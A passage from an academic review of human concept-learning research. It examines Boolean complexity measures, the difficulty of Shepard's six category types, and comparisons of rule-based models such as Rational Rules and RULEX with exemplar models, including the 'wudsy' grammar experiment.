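Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, offered a different explanation based on Boolean complexity. A concept's Boolean complexity is the number of feature mentions, not counting the connectives, in the shortest formula for it that uses only "and", "or" and "not". Since each feature has only two values, "not black" is the same as "white" and counts as one mention.

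To compute the complexity of type II, start with a list of its members:

(black and square and large) or (black and square and small) or (white and triangle and large) or (white and triangle and small)

This has 12 mentions. The first two members differ only in size, so they merge into "black and square", and the last two merge in the same way:

(black and square) or (white and triangle)

No shorter formula is equivalent to this one, so the complexity of type II is 4.

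The members of type III are the small white triangle, the large white triangle, the small white square and the large black triangle. Feldman combined the first three into "white and not both square and large" and kept the fourth as it was:

(white and not (square and large)) or (black and triangle and large)

That makes six mentions. Feldman's values for the six types, in order, are 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the order of difficulty that Shepard and his colleagues found.

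To test more than six types of concept, Feldman used all 41 types that have three or four two-valued features and two to four examples. In 35 of these, the examples are outnumbered by the non-examples, so he also tested versions with the two groups swapped, for a total of 76 concepts. The objects were drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Each of the 215 participants saw all the amoebas for a concept on one screen, with the examples in the upper half and the non-examples in the lower half. After 10 to 20 seconds, they had to classify the same amoebas one by one.

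Accuracy fell steadily as Boolean complexity rose. It was also higher when there were fewer examples than non-examples, an effect Feldman calls parity. Complexity and parity together explained 50% of the variance in accuracy. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird attribute almost 20 percentage points of this to parity, which leaves about 30 for complexity. When Feldman averaged over parity and compared only concepts with the same number of features and members, complexity explained 37% to 98% of the variance. But some of these comparisons involved just three types of concept, and a straight line can easily fit three points well.

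The parity effect suggests another explanation for an older finding. Researchers in the 1960s established that people learn "and" more easily than "or", and many later theories assumed a preference for "and". With two features, "black and square" is true of one of the four combinations and "black or square" is true of three. Both rules separate one combination from the other three, and they differ only in which side counts as the positive examples. Both have a Boolean complexity of 2, so Feldman argues that "and" may be easier simply because it has fewer positive examples. If so, the finding isn't evidence that "and" is a more basic operation than "or". Boolean complexity can't explain the parity effect itself, however, because a concept and its reverse always have the same complexity.

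Goodman, Feldman and colleagues cite these results in support of a prior that gives longer rules lower probability. The support is indirect, because participants saw every amoeba with its correct label, so only one way of dividing them fit the evidence. Their difficulty was finding and remembering a compact description, whereas the learner in a Bayesian rule model has to choose between rules that make different predictions about unseen objects.

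### The shortest formulas were not the shortest

Finding the shortest formula for a concept is computationally intractable in general, and Feldman relied on shortcuts such as factoring. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found simpler formulas for some of the concepts. Type III is one of them. It needs only four mentions:

(white and small) or (triangle and large)

Type IV needs five:

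(white and (triangle or small)) or (triangle and small)

The corrected values for the six types are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. People had found type II easier than type III, but the two now have the same value. Types III, IV and V have three different values, although people had found them about equally hard.

After the correction, the broad relationship between length and difficulty remains, but the exact match with Shepard's ranking, which had motivated the study, does not. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, reports that 9 of the 41 original values were too high. For the 41 types without their reversed versions, the original values explain 45% of the variance in accuracy, and values closer to the true minimum explain 42%.

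One could defend the original values by arguing that people also use shortcuts and so miss the shortest formula. That claim about how people search for rules would need its own evidence. The available evidence suggests that people rarely arrive at minimal formulas. In an experiment that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird published in 2011, people learned which positions of three switches turned on a light and then described the rule in their own words. Only 2% of the descriptions were minimal Boolean ones.

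### When type II loses its advantage

The difficulty ranking that the formulas have to explain is less stable than it first appeared. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) describes a literature review and new experiments by Kurtz and other colleagues. People learned type II faster than types III to V only when the instructions encouraged them to look for rules or attend to particular features. With neutral instructions, there was no difference. The people who learned type II also fell into two groups, one very fast and the other quite slow, so the average may depend largely on how many of each a sample contains. Lewandowsky (2011) likewise found that people learned types II to V at intermediate speeds, and that those with more working-memory capacity learned the categories better.

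The order of difficulty also depends on the objects. People can easily attend to an object's shape and ignore its size, and psychologists call such dimensions separable. The hue, brightness and saturation of a colour are much harder to attend to separately, and are called integral. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, tested 288 students on the six types of problem, 48 on each, with patches of colour as the objects. The order from easiest to hardest was now I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Type II was significantly harder than types III and IV, but the difference between types II and V was not statistically significant.

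Pape and colleagues call this the general order because parts of it also appear with other learners. Four rhesus monkeys found type II harder than types III to V. Children aged three, five and eight attempted only types I to IV and found type II the hardest. The order that seemed to support Boolean complexity so strongly occurs when adults classify objects with separable features.

ALCOVE, the exemplar model that Nosofsky and Palmeri used, can explain both orders. It can learn to give some features more weight than others when it compares objects, and when it does, it predicts the order that Shepard and his colleagues found. When Nosofsky and Palmeri fitted it to their colour data, the best-fitting learning rate for these weights was zero. With that rate, the model predicted the new order exactly and accounted for 94% of the variance in error rates across the whole course of learning. Nosofsky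 and Palmeri caution that the colours made every type slower to learn, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

ALCOVE predicts the traditional ranking of the six types without using rules, so the ranking can't establish that people learn by finding rules. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird list several other models that predict the ranking by very different means, including Rational Rules. They conclude that the ranking is a useful first benchmark but doesn't distinguish between the competing models. The larger set of 76 concepts is a more demanding test. Feldman later fitted ALCOVE to all of them, and Vigo reports that the model explained only 21% of the variance.

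### Other ways to measure simplicity

Boolean complexity has rivals that do not measure the length of a formula. The one that Vigo proposes starts from the idea that a category is simpler if changing a feature leaves it more nearly the same. Take type II and swap large for small in every member. The result is the same four objects, so the category scores 1 for size. Swap black for white, and none of the resulting objects is in the category, so it scores 0 for colour, and it scores 0 for shape for the same reason. The square root of the sum of the squared scores is the category's degree of invariance, in this case 1. The complexity is then

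number of members / (invariance + 1)

which gives 4/2 = 2 for type II. Because the number of members is in the formula, the measure also predicts an effect of parity. It gives "and" a complexity of 1 and "or" a complexity of 1.54.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird instead count mental models, each representing a possible kind of member. A learner begins with one model for each member and drops any feature that makes no difference to membership given the others. In type II, the large and small black squares become a single model, "black square", and the two white triangles become another, so two models remain. The final set resembles a rule in disjunctive normal form, the format used in Rational Rules.

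A third measure, from Pape and colleagues, adds up the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, of an object's category when someone knows none, one, two or all three of its features. In type II, knowing any one feature leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing both colour and shape leaves none, but knowing any other pair still leaves 1 bit. The total is therefore 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 for a learner who can pick the most informative features, and 1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0 = 2.67 when averaged over all possible choices of features. The first version is meant for separable features and the second for integral ones.

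| Type | Boolean complexity, original | Boolean complexity, corrected | Invariance measure | Mental models | Entropy, best features | Entropy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1.66 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 2.14 | 2 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 2.14 | 3 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 2.34 | 3 | 2.31 | 2.60 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 4.00 | 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

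Every measure ranks type I as the simplest and type VI as the most complex, and the measures differ only in how they rank the types in between. The last column matches the order for colours exactly. Like corrected Boolean complexity, the count of mental models wrongly ties type II with type III.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that the number of mental models explains 57% of the variance in difficulty across Feldman's 76 concepts. A second measure of Feldman's, which breaks a concept down into simpler regularities, explains about 50%, and Vigo's measure explains about 42%, though Vigo's rises to 64% on the 41 types without their reversed versions. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird are arguing for their own theory, and the margins are modest. They also found that mental models and Feldman's second measure each explained some variance that the other did not, so neither fully accounts for difficulty.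 People clearly find simpler concepts easier to learn, but the difficulty rankings are compatible with several definitions of "simpler", some of which involve no logical formulas.

### What a ranking reveals about primitives

Boolean complexity predicts a concept's difficulty from the length of a formula that may contain "and", "or" and "not" but not xor. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird see no good reason to exclude xor, and say that the predictions are much less successful when it is allowed.

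If xor were a primitive and, like the other connectives, added nothing to a rule's length, type II would shrink to two mentions, "not (black xor square)". Type V would shrink to three, because an object belongs if and only if "black" and "large square" are both true of it or both false. Type VI would also shrink to three, "not (black xor square xor large)", while types III and IV would stay at four and five. Type VI, which people find hardest, would then be simpler than types III and IV, which they find easier. This looks like strong evidence that people lack xor as a primitive.

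This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a Bayesian rule model could include xor as a primitive but give it a low probability. To reflect this, the last column of the next table counts each use of xor as one and a half feature mentions.

| Type | and, or, not | with xor at no cost | with xor at a cost of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| III | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | 5 | 5 | 5 |
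| V | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| VI | 10 | 3 | 6 |

With this penalty, type II is easier than types III to V, which are close together, and type VI is the hardest. This matches the traditional order better than the corrected values for "and", "or" and "not" do. Any penalty between one and two mentions gives the same result. Since the penalty is adjustable and there are only six types to explain, this isn't good evidence for xor either. The ranking rules out an xor with a low penalty, but it can't distinguish learners who lack xor from those who have it and seldom use it.

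People's own descriptions suggest that even a library with xor may be too small. In the experiment with the switches, many participants went beyond Boolean connectives and wrote, for example, that two switches had to be "in the same position", or referred to "all" the switches or to how many were turned to the right. In a second experiment, one concept was that the light comes on when the switches are all on or all off. In terms of "and", "or" and "not" this takes six mentions, and every theory predicted that it would be difficult, but people found it easy. The words in a description may differ from the operations that someone used to learn the concept, so this is only a hint that people have "same" or "all" as primitives. (Kemp has since applied the idea of description length to concepts with relations and quantifiers.)

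A ranking also discards most of the information about how people learned. When the examples so far fit both "red or square" and "red xor square", a person's guess about the next red square is evidence about the prior probability they give to rules that use xor. The ranking loses this evidence because it is based on total errors across all guesses, averaged over people who saw the objects in different orders.

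## Generalisation to new items in category experiments

Goodman and colleagues tested Rational Rules mainly on how people classify objects they had not seen during training. Most of the data came from older experiments, and other researchers had already fitted two rival models to them. One is the context model, an early exemplar model that Medin and Schaffer proposed in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978). The other is RULEX, from Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley's *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning* (1994), which combines simple rules with memory for occasional exceptions.

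### Nine training objects and seven new ones

Medin and Schaffer designed two categories that no simple rule separates. Each object has four features with two values each, so there are 16 possible objects. Five are training examples of category A, four are training examples of category B, and the other seven appear only in the final test. In *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning* (Palmeri and Nosofsky, 1993), the objects were drawings of rocket ships that differed in wings, nose, porthole and tail. Participants guessed whether each training ship came from planet A or planet B and were then told the answer. After 16 rounds, they classified all 16 ships without feedback.

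The table shows how often people chose category A when Nosofsky and colleagues repeated the experiment, along with the predictions of Rational Rules. The last column gives the predictions of a simplified version of the model, explained below.

| Object | Features 1 to 4 | People | Rational Rules | Four rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0001 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| A2 | 0101 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
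| A3 | 0100 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| A4 | 0010 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| A5 | 1000 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| B1 | 0011 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| B2 | 1001 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| B3 | 1110 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| B4 | 1111 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| new | 0110 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| new | 0111 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| new | 0000 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| new | 1101 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| new | 1010 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
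| new | 1100 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| new | 1011 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Rational Rules and RULEX both have an R² of 0.98 on these averages, and the context model has 0.96, so the averages barely distinguish the three. Goodman and colleagues stress that their model has one free parameter, b, while each of the others has at least four and the full version of RULEX has nine. This comparison slightly favours Rational Rules because R² is a squared correlation here, so it doesn't penalise predictions for being too extreme, such as 0.95 for the object 0000 when people gave 0.82. The model's second parameter, the chance that someone gives an answer they believe is wrong, would pull the predictions towards the middle, but a correlation allows for that adjustment without counting it as a free parameter.

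The best fit has b = 1, which means the learner treats any example as an outlier with 37% probability. The feedback in the experiment was always correct, so b probably measures how willing people are to settle for a rule that mostly works.

### Graded answers from all-or-none rules

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others showed that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. This finding was a serious objection to rule-based theories, because an object either satisfies a rule or doesn't. It was one reason most psychologists turned to theories based on similarity.

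Averaging over rules answers the objection, as the last column of the table shows. Each rule gives a definite yes or no, but their average, weighted by posterior probability, can take many values between 0 and 1. When b = 1, the four most probable rules are "feature 1 is 0", "feature 3 is 0", "feature 4 is 0" and "feature 2 is 0", with posterior probabilities of 0.40, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 after rescaling to sum to 1. The object 0010 satisfies every rule except "feature 3 is 0", so its weighted average is 0.60.

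The object 0000 is the prototype of category A, since it differs from four of the five training examples in just one feature. People did not see it in training, yet they put it in category A about as often as they did the best-classified training example. The average predicts this because 0000 satisfies all four rules. The object 1111 satisfies none of them, so it is the clearest member of category B.

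People put A2 in category A more often than A4 or A5. This is harder to explain by similarity to a prototype, because A2 differs from the prototype, 0000, in two features, while A4 and A5 differ in only one. An exemplar model can explain the result because A2 is one feature away from A1 and A3 and at least two away from every example of category B. Psychologists often took the result as evidence that people remember examples. In Rational Rules, A2 has an advantage because it satisfies both of the most probable rules, while A4 and A5 each violate one of them.

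Many prototype models also predict that people should find categories easier if a weighted sum of the features can separate them. In a 1981 experiment, Medin and Schwanenflugel found the opposite for some closely matched pairs of categories. One category had the members 0011, 1100 and 0000, and the other objects were 1111, 1010 and 0101. No weighted sum can separate these, because 0011 and 1100 together have the same total as 1010 and 0101. But a rule with four feature mentions can: "features 1 and 2 are both 0, or features 3 and 4 are both 0". The matched category that a weighted sum could separate had no perfect rule this short, and people made more errors on it. Rational Rules and RULEX both predict this difference without any fitting.

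Averaging over hypotheses produces graded answers only when no single hypothesis dominates. In the number game, people's ratings were all-or-none when the examples were powers of two. But when Tenenbaum showed them 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings fell gradually as numbers got further from the examples, because many overlapping intervals fit these four numbers about equally well. Averaging therefore can't explain why someone who is certain of one rule would still find some members more typical than others.

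The four-rule average has an R² of about 0.97 with people's answers, almost as high as the full model's, although none of the four rules contains "and" or "or". People's average answers therefore provide almost no evidence about which connectives they have as primitives.

### Patterns of answers from individuals

Averages can hide differences between people, so Nosofsky and colleagues also looked at how each person classified all seven new objects, which allows 2⁷ = 128 patterns of answers. RULEX was built to explain such differences between people. Navarro (2005), in *Analyzing the RULEX Model of Category Learning*, describes how a simulated learner proceeds:

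1. It tries rules about a single feature and drops each one at the first mistake.
2. If they all fail, it looks for a rule about one or two features that works well enough.
3. It then memorises exceptions to that rule.

Chance affects which rules and exceptions the model tries, so learners end up with different ones. For example, one learner might use the rule "category A if feature 1 is 0" and store two exceptions that ignore feature 2: objects with 1 on feature 1 and 0 on features 3 and 4 belong to A, and objects with 0 on feature 1 and 1 on features 3 and 4 belong to B.

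Palmeri and Nosofsky tested 227 students and analysed the half who made the fewest errors at the end of training. Only 31 of the 128 possible patterns occurred, and three of them stood out.

| Pattern | 0110 | 0111 | 0000 | 1101 | 1010 | 1100 | 1011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is 0 | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Feature 3 is 0 | B | B | A | A | B | A | B |
| Third pattern | A | B | A | B | B | A | B |

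RULEX and the exemplar model ALCOVE each explained about 99% of the variance in the average answers. For the frequencies of the patterns, RULEX explained 68% and ALCOVE 51%. RULEX correctly predicted that the two single-feature patterns would be common but greatly underestimated the third, while ALCOVE did the reverse. ALCOVE was at a disadvantage, though, because the version tested had no differences between learners, whereas RULEX simulated 5,000 learners who could each find their own rules. In later interviews, some students reported using simple rules and others said they just memorised the ships. Palmeri and Nosofsky suggest that a model combining rules and examples might fit best.

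They interpret the third pattern as a sign that people compared new ships with remembered ones, but rules can produce it too. "At least two of features 1, 3 and 4 are 0" classifies all nine training objects correctly and gives exactly this pattern, as does the rule with two exceptions described above. Rational Rules also underestimates how common the pattern is. In disjunctive normal form, the "at least two" rule lists all three pairs of features, which takes six feature mentions and gives it a low prior. The rule could be much shorter in a library with a counting operation. The answers alone can't show whether people counted, learned exceptions or relied on similarity.

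When Goodman and colleagues fitted the patterns from the 1994 study by assuming that each person draws one rule from the posterior, Rational Rules had an R² of 0.85. RULEX, which uses several more parameters, had 0.86. A model that matches the averages perfectly but treats everyone as identical scores only 0.24. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998) write in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces* that the context model "failed dramatically". These results are better evidence for rules than the averages are. In a conference version, Goodman and colleagues found a slightly better fit, 0.87, when they assumed that each person had two or three rules. Having several rules would also allow an individual's answers to be graded.

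One weakness is that fitting the patterns required b = 4, while fitting the averages required b = 1. RULEX predicted the patterns reasonably well with parameters that Nosofsky and colleagues had fitted only to the averages.

People's answers also change with practice. Johansen and Palmeri (2002), in *Are there representational shifts during category learning?*, found that individuals relied on single features at first and later answered as if they were comparing objects with remembered examples. This is a problem for a theory in which people only use simple rules. Rational Rules predicts part of the change, since it also moves towards more complex rules with training.

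The older models have a clearer advantage when features vary continuously. Rational Rules, which can use rules such as "feature 1 is below 3", has an R² of 0.82 on averaged data from two of Nosofsky and Palmeri's experiments. In the first experiment, where students classified ellipses that varied in shape and brightness, RULEX explained 99.8% of the variance in the average answers with nine free parameters, and an exemplar model explained 99.5% with three.

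### Selective attention and correlated features

Rational Rules has no attention weights like those in ALCOVE, but its prior favours reusing features, so a rule that uses a few features has a higher prior probability than an equally long rule that uses many. The examples determine which features the most probable rules use, because rules about uninformative features misclassify more examples and lose posterior probability. In the fit to Medin and Schaffer's categories, features 1 and 3 have most of the posterior weight, followed by feature 4 and then feature 2.

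The model's predictions for Shepard's six types of category show that the preference for reuse is only part of the explanation. With b = 3, Rational Rules predicts error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48% for types I to VI, which matches the traditional order. In types III to V, a rule about one feature is right for six of the eight objects, so the model would have an error rate of about 25% if it mostly used such rules. In type II, such a rule is right for only half the objects, so the longer, correct rule has a greater advantage. With b = 1, the model tolerates more mistakes and predicts more errors for type II than for types III to V. People show this order when the objects are patches of colour, but Goodman and colleagues don't know whether the match is a coincidence.

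In 1982, Medin and three colleagues tested what happens when accuracy requires attending to a combination of features. Features 3 and 4 had the same value in every example of category A and different values in every example of category B. Features 1 and 2 each predicted the correct category for six of the eight examples. When McKinley and Nosofsky repeated the experiment in 1993, people mostly used features 1 and 2 at first and later relied on the correlation between features 3 and 4. For example, they put the new object 1110 in category A 73% of the time after one round of training, but 36% of the time at the end. Rational Rules explains 69% of the variance in the early answers with b = 1 and 95% in the late answers with b = 7. RULEX explains 67% and 99%, respectively.

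The 95% hides a weakness. Half of the objects in the test were training examples, which both people and the model classified almost perfectly. On the eight new objects, people's final answers agreed with the correlation about 66% of the time, while the model predicts only 56%. The reason is that exactly four rules with four feature mentions fit all the training examples. One is the biconditional:

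(3 is 1 and 4 is 1) or (3 is 0 and 4 is 0)

Another gives the opposite answer for every new object:

(1 is 1 and 3 is 0) or (2 is 1 and 3 is 1)

The reuse prior favours the first rule because it involves two features instead of three, but only by a ratio of four to three. With "if and only if" as a primitive, the first rule would be shorter than its competitors and could have a much larger advantage. RULEX can use such a rule without an extra penalty, because its two-feature rules can put 00 and 11 in one category and 01 and 10 in the other. This may be why it fits better. The result hints that people have "if and only if" as a primitive, but a stronger preference for reusing features would also raise the model's prediction.

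### Seven features and few examples

In the older experiments, people trained on at least half of all possible objects, and researchers had chosen the categories by hand. Goodman and colleagues wanted a test with many features and few examples, without selecting categories that might suit one model. They drew amoebas with seven two-valued features, such as body shape, number of nuclei and whether they had fins, which allowed 128 different amoebas. For each imaginary species, a participant saw three to six randomly chosen members and two non-members for 15 to 30 seconds, and then classified all 128 without feedback. The 47 students completed 140 of these runs in total.

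With b fixed at 1 and the chance of a wrong response fixed at 10%, the log-likelihood of the 128 answers in a run averaged −54, compared with −89 for guessing. The model therefore gave people's actual answers a geometric mean probability of 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper describes the improvement as 34 orders of magnitude, but these are factors of e, equivalent to about 15 factors of ten. Fitting both parameters separately to each run raised the average log-likelihood to −44, or about 71% per answer.

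Goodman and colleagues also estimated which rule each person had used. One participant's answers agreed 97% with "feature 5 is 0". That rule misclassified one of the five examples, although "feature 1 is 1" was just as short and fit them all. Most people seemed to use rules about one or two features, but the method favours that conclusion because it picks the best rule from those that already have high probability under the model, and these tend to be short.

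The researchers then grouped all the answers by the model's predicted probability of a "yes" and compared the prediction for each group with how often people had said "yes". The R² was 0.97. This shows that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, but not that it can predict most individual answers. A model that predicted the overall rate of "yes" answers for every amoeba would also be calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish one amoeba from another. The paper reports no fits of RULEX or an exemplar model to this experiment, so there is no evidence that Rational Rules does better than either.

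### One format for every rule

All these fits used disjunctive normal form with the same library. Goodman and colleagues chose this grammar for simplicity and do not endorse it as the correct one. They outline two alternatives, one that describes a category by "if... then" laws and one that combines a rule with exceptions, but do not fit either to these experiments. They argue that a library unable to express every possible category, such as one without "and", would fail to match the flexibility of human learning. This excludes very few libraries, since NAND alone can express every category.

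The fits are good evidence that people often learn categories by finding short rules, but they provide little evidence about which primitives those rules contain. Much of the model's success comes from rules about one or two features, which are short in most plausible libraries of primitives. Comparing libraries requires concepts whose rules differ more in length between libraries. Piantadosi and colleagues later used such concepts to test disjunctive normal form against other formats.

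## Learning curves for Boolean rules

Piantadosi and colleagues designed the wudsy experiment to compare libraries directly. They recorded people's answers throughout learning, so the data include mistakes made along the way as well as final answers. The experiment ran online with 1,596 participants and 108 rules, of which 34 are Boolean and the rest refer to other objects in the set.

Later papers give different totals for the number of rules. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, and Loo and colleagues count 112 in the released data, while Lake and colleagues keep the figure of 108. The reason for the difference is unclear. But Loo's and Lake's groups both count 34 Boolean rules, so the four extra rules must be quantified ones, which are not used in the comparison of Boolean libraries.

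### What participants saw and did

The researchers told participants that "wudsy" was a word in an alien language that applied to some of the objects in a set, and that whether it applied to an object might depend on the others in the set. Each participant then saw 25 sets, one at a time, each with one to five randomly chosen objects. The objects were circles, squares and triangles in three colours and three sizes. Participants marked the objects they thought were wudsy and then saw the correct answers, with a five-second wait if any of their marks were wrong. Earlier sets stayed on the screen with their correct answers, so participants didn't have to memorise them. Each participant made about 75 yes-or-no decisions in total.

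For each rule, the researchers prepared two lists of 25 sets. About 20 people completed each list, all seeing the same sets in the same order, so one can calculate the share of people who called each object wudsy after the same evidence. The researchers also shuffled the colours and shapes between participants, so one person's "circle and blue" could be another's "triangle and green".

Participants could learn several rules. The median was two, but one person worked through 80 and must eventually have had a good idea of what sort of rule to expect. The model does not account for this practice. The researchers discarded people who completed fewer than five sets and people whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations below the average for their rule. The accuracy criterion removed 3.9% of the data on average.

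People were right 78% of the time overall, compared with 56% by chance. The chance figure assumes that people guess at random but say "yes" as often as the rule is true. If a rule is true of 30% of the objects, someone who says "yes" to a random 30% is right with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 58%. Lake and colleagues describe the 56% as the score for always answering "no", but with this rule that strategy would be right 70% of the time. On the Boolean rules in the held-out lists, Loo and colleagues report that people were right 86% of the time overall and 93% in the last quarter.

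Several older findings reappeared. People learned "circle and blue" more easily than "circle or blue", and they found "blue or green", which uses one dimension, easier than "circle or blue", which uses two. The three rules built on xor were the hardest of the 34. A rule's difficulty depended little on which list people saw, since average accuracy on one list explained 81% of the variance on the other.

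Accuracy is a poor guide to what someone has learned, because a person can score well with a rule that is only close to the right one. Piantadosi and colleagues also asked participants to describe what "wudsy" meant after sets 5, 10 and 25, but many descriptions were ambiguous. For example, people wrote "tallest" both for a rule that allowed ties and for one that didn't. The researchers take this as some evidence that people did not represent the rules in English, since English often leaves the rule underspecified.

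Individual answers are more informative. When the correct rule is "circle and not blue", for example, the model at first favours "circle". If a blue circle appears at that stage, the model predicts that many people will wrongly accept it, so accuracy should dip. People's learning curves contain many such dips, where a large share of participants make the same mistake about the same object. Different libraries predict dips in different places because each makes different wrong rules short enough for the model to favour.

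### One inference inside another

Finding the best library takes two inferences: the learner infers the rule, and the researchers infer the learner's settings, such as how probable "not" is in the grammar. For example, if people keep accepting blue circles longer than the model does, a lower probability for "not" may improve the match.

Piantadosi and colleagues fitted each grammar to the answers from one list per rule, fixed its settings at their best values, and compared the grammars by the log-likelihood of the answers from the other list. A grammar with many adjustable settings can fit accidents in the first lists, but doing so doesn't improve its predictions for the second lists. They used this method because a full Bayesian comparison, which would calculate the probability of each grammar given all the answers, averaged over every possible setting, is intractable.

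Testing on held-out lists protects against overfitting to particular examples, but not to the choice of rules. As Lake and colleagues point out, those lists contain new sequences of examples for the same rules. This matters when interpreting the fitted settings. In the best Boolean grammar, "blue" is much more probable than "green" or "yellow", and "circle" is about twice as probable as the other shapes. Piantadosi and colleagues interpret the second result as a bias towards circles. But they had shuffled the colours and shapes, so "circle" in the analysis stood for different shapes for different people, and a real preference for circles should have averaged out.

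The high probabilities of blue and circles more likely come from the researchers' choice of rules. Every Boolean rule that mentions a colour mentions blue, and every one that mentions a shape mentions circles. Raising the probability of these two features helps the model learn the rules as fast as people did, in the held-out lists as well as the others. All the grammars have the same features and can benefit in this way, so the effect probably doesn't distort the comparison between them much. But it does mean that the fitted probabilities don't simply measure what people find natural.

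### Nine grammars and four baselines

The comparison starts from a grammar with "and", "or" and "not" in any combination. Of three other grammars, one adds implication ("if A then B", which is false only when A is true and B is false), another adds the biconditional ("iff"), and the third adds both. These additions don't let the grammar express any new rules, but each makes some rules shorter. With the biconditional, for example, "circle xor blue" can be written as "not (circle iff blue)".

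Three more grammars restrict how the parts of a rule fit together. Disjunctive normal form, the format of Rational Rules, is an "or" of "and"s, and conjunctive normal form is an "and" of "or"s. The third grammar uses "and" to join Horn clauses, which are statements of the form "if A and B and C, then D". Horn clauses are popular with artificial intelligence programmers because there are fast algorithms for reasoning with them, but they make some everyday rules awkward to write. For example, "circle or blue" can be written as "if triangle then blue, and if square then blue". The last two grammars have a single connective each, NAND or its counterpart NOR ("not or").

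Of the four baselines, one takes the grammar with both additions and gives all rules the same prior probability, so it has no preference for short ones. Another is an exemplar model. The third can only consider single features, and the last learns nothing except how often to say "yes". (The researchers also fitted a smooth logistic curve to people's accuracy on each list, but such a curve makes no predictions for a new list.)

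| Model | Held-out log-likelihood | Points behind the best | R², single answers | R², average accuracy per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and, or, not + implication + biconditional | −16,297 | 0 | .88 | .60 |
| and, or, not + biconditional | −16,305 | 8 | .88 | .64 |
| conjunctive normal form | −16,332 | 36 | .89 | .69 |
| disjunctive normal form | −16,344 | 47 | .89 | .66 |
| and, or, not | −16,427 | 130 | .87 | .70 |
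| and, or, not + implication | −16,441 | 144 | .87 | .70 |
| Horn clauses | −16,482 | 185 | .87 | .65 |
| NAND only | −16,816 | 519 | .84 | .61 |
| NOR only | −16,860 | 563 | .85 | .58 |
| no preference for short rules | −19,122 | 2,825 | .77 | .06 |
| exemplar model | −23,634 | 7,338 | .55 | .15 |
| single features only | −31,671 | 15,374 | .54 | .14 |
| rate of "yes" only | −37,913 | 21,616 | .03 | .04 |

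On lists not used to fit it, the best grammar explains 88% of the variation in how many people said "yes" to each object. It also reproduces many of the dips. Where its curve differs from people's, it usually has a dip in the right place but of the wrong depth. The model's dips come from the prior, which the researchers fitted to other lists, and from the examples people had seen by then, not from a setting for any particular object.

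The largest gap among the rule models is between those that favour short rules and the one that doesn't. The true gap may be even larger, because every model used a pool of rules saved from a search that already favoured short ones.

### How rich is the library?

Piantadosi and colleagues conclude that people probably have a richer set of connectives than "and", "or" and "not". This claim should be checked separately for each of the two primitives they added.

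There is almost no evidence for implication. Adding it to "and", "or" and "not" lowers the score by 14 points, and adding it to the grammar with the biconditional raises the score by 8. Its fitted probability in the best grammar is about 0.001, so a rule that uses it starts with a large handicap. The researchers estimate that it would take 10 to 15 correctly classified objects to overcome this handicap.

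The biconditional does better, adding 122 points without implication in the library and 144 points with it. There are roughly 56,000 held-out answers (34 rules, about 75 objects per list and about 22 people per list), so a gain of 130 points means that the better grammar gives each answer a probability about 0.2% higher on average, in relative terms. Even this would be overwhelming evidence if all the answers were independent. But they come from only 34 rules, and people on the same list share the same examples, so a few unusual rules could produce the whole gain.

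According to Piantadosi and colleagues, including the biconditional affects the predicted learning curves most for rules that require xor, and even those curves do not change much. The experiment has three such rules, which are "circle xor blue", "circle xor not blue" and "not (circle xor blue)". The second and third are true of exactly the same objects, and the first is true of all the others. The case for the biconditional therefore depends heavily on how people learned one distinction and its reverse.

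A Wilcoxon signed-ranks test gives a similar impression. It takes the difference between two grammars on each held-out data point, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether one grammar has the advantage more consistently. After correction for multiple comparisons, the best grammar was not significantly better than the grammar with "and", "or" and "not", the biconditional alone, or either normal form. Because the test uses ranks, a large gain on a few answers counts for less than a small gain on many, so it can easily miss an advantage confined to xor rules. The researchers also describe their correction as probably too conservative. The test therefore shows only that the biconditional's advantage isn't widespread, not that the biconditional is useless.

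The same four grammars, the two with the biconditional and the two normal forms, ranked highest when the researchers ran the fitting procedure several times, though their order changed. The gap between these four and the rest therefore isn't an accident of the random search. But every run used the same people and the same rules, so we can't tell from them whether the gap would appear in a new experiment.

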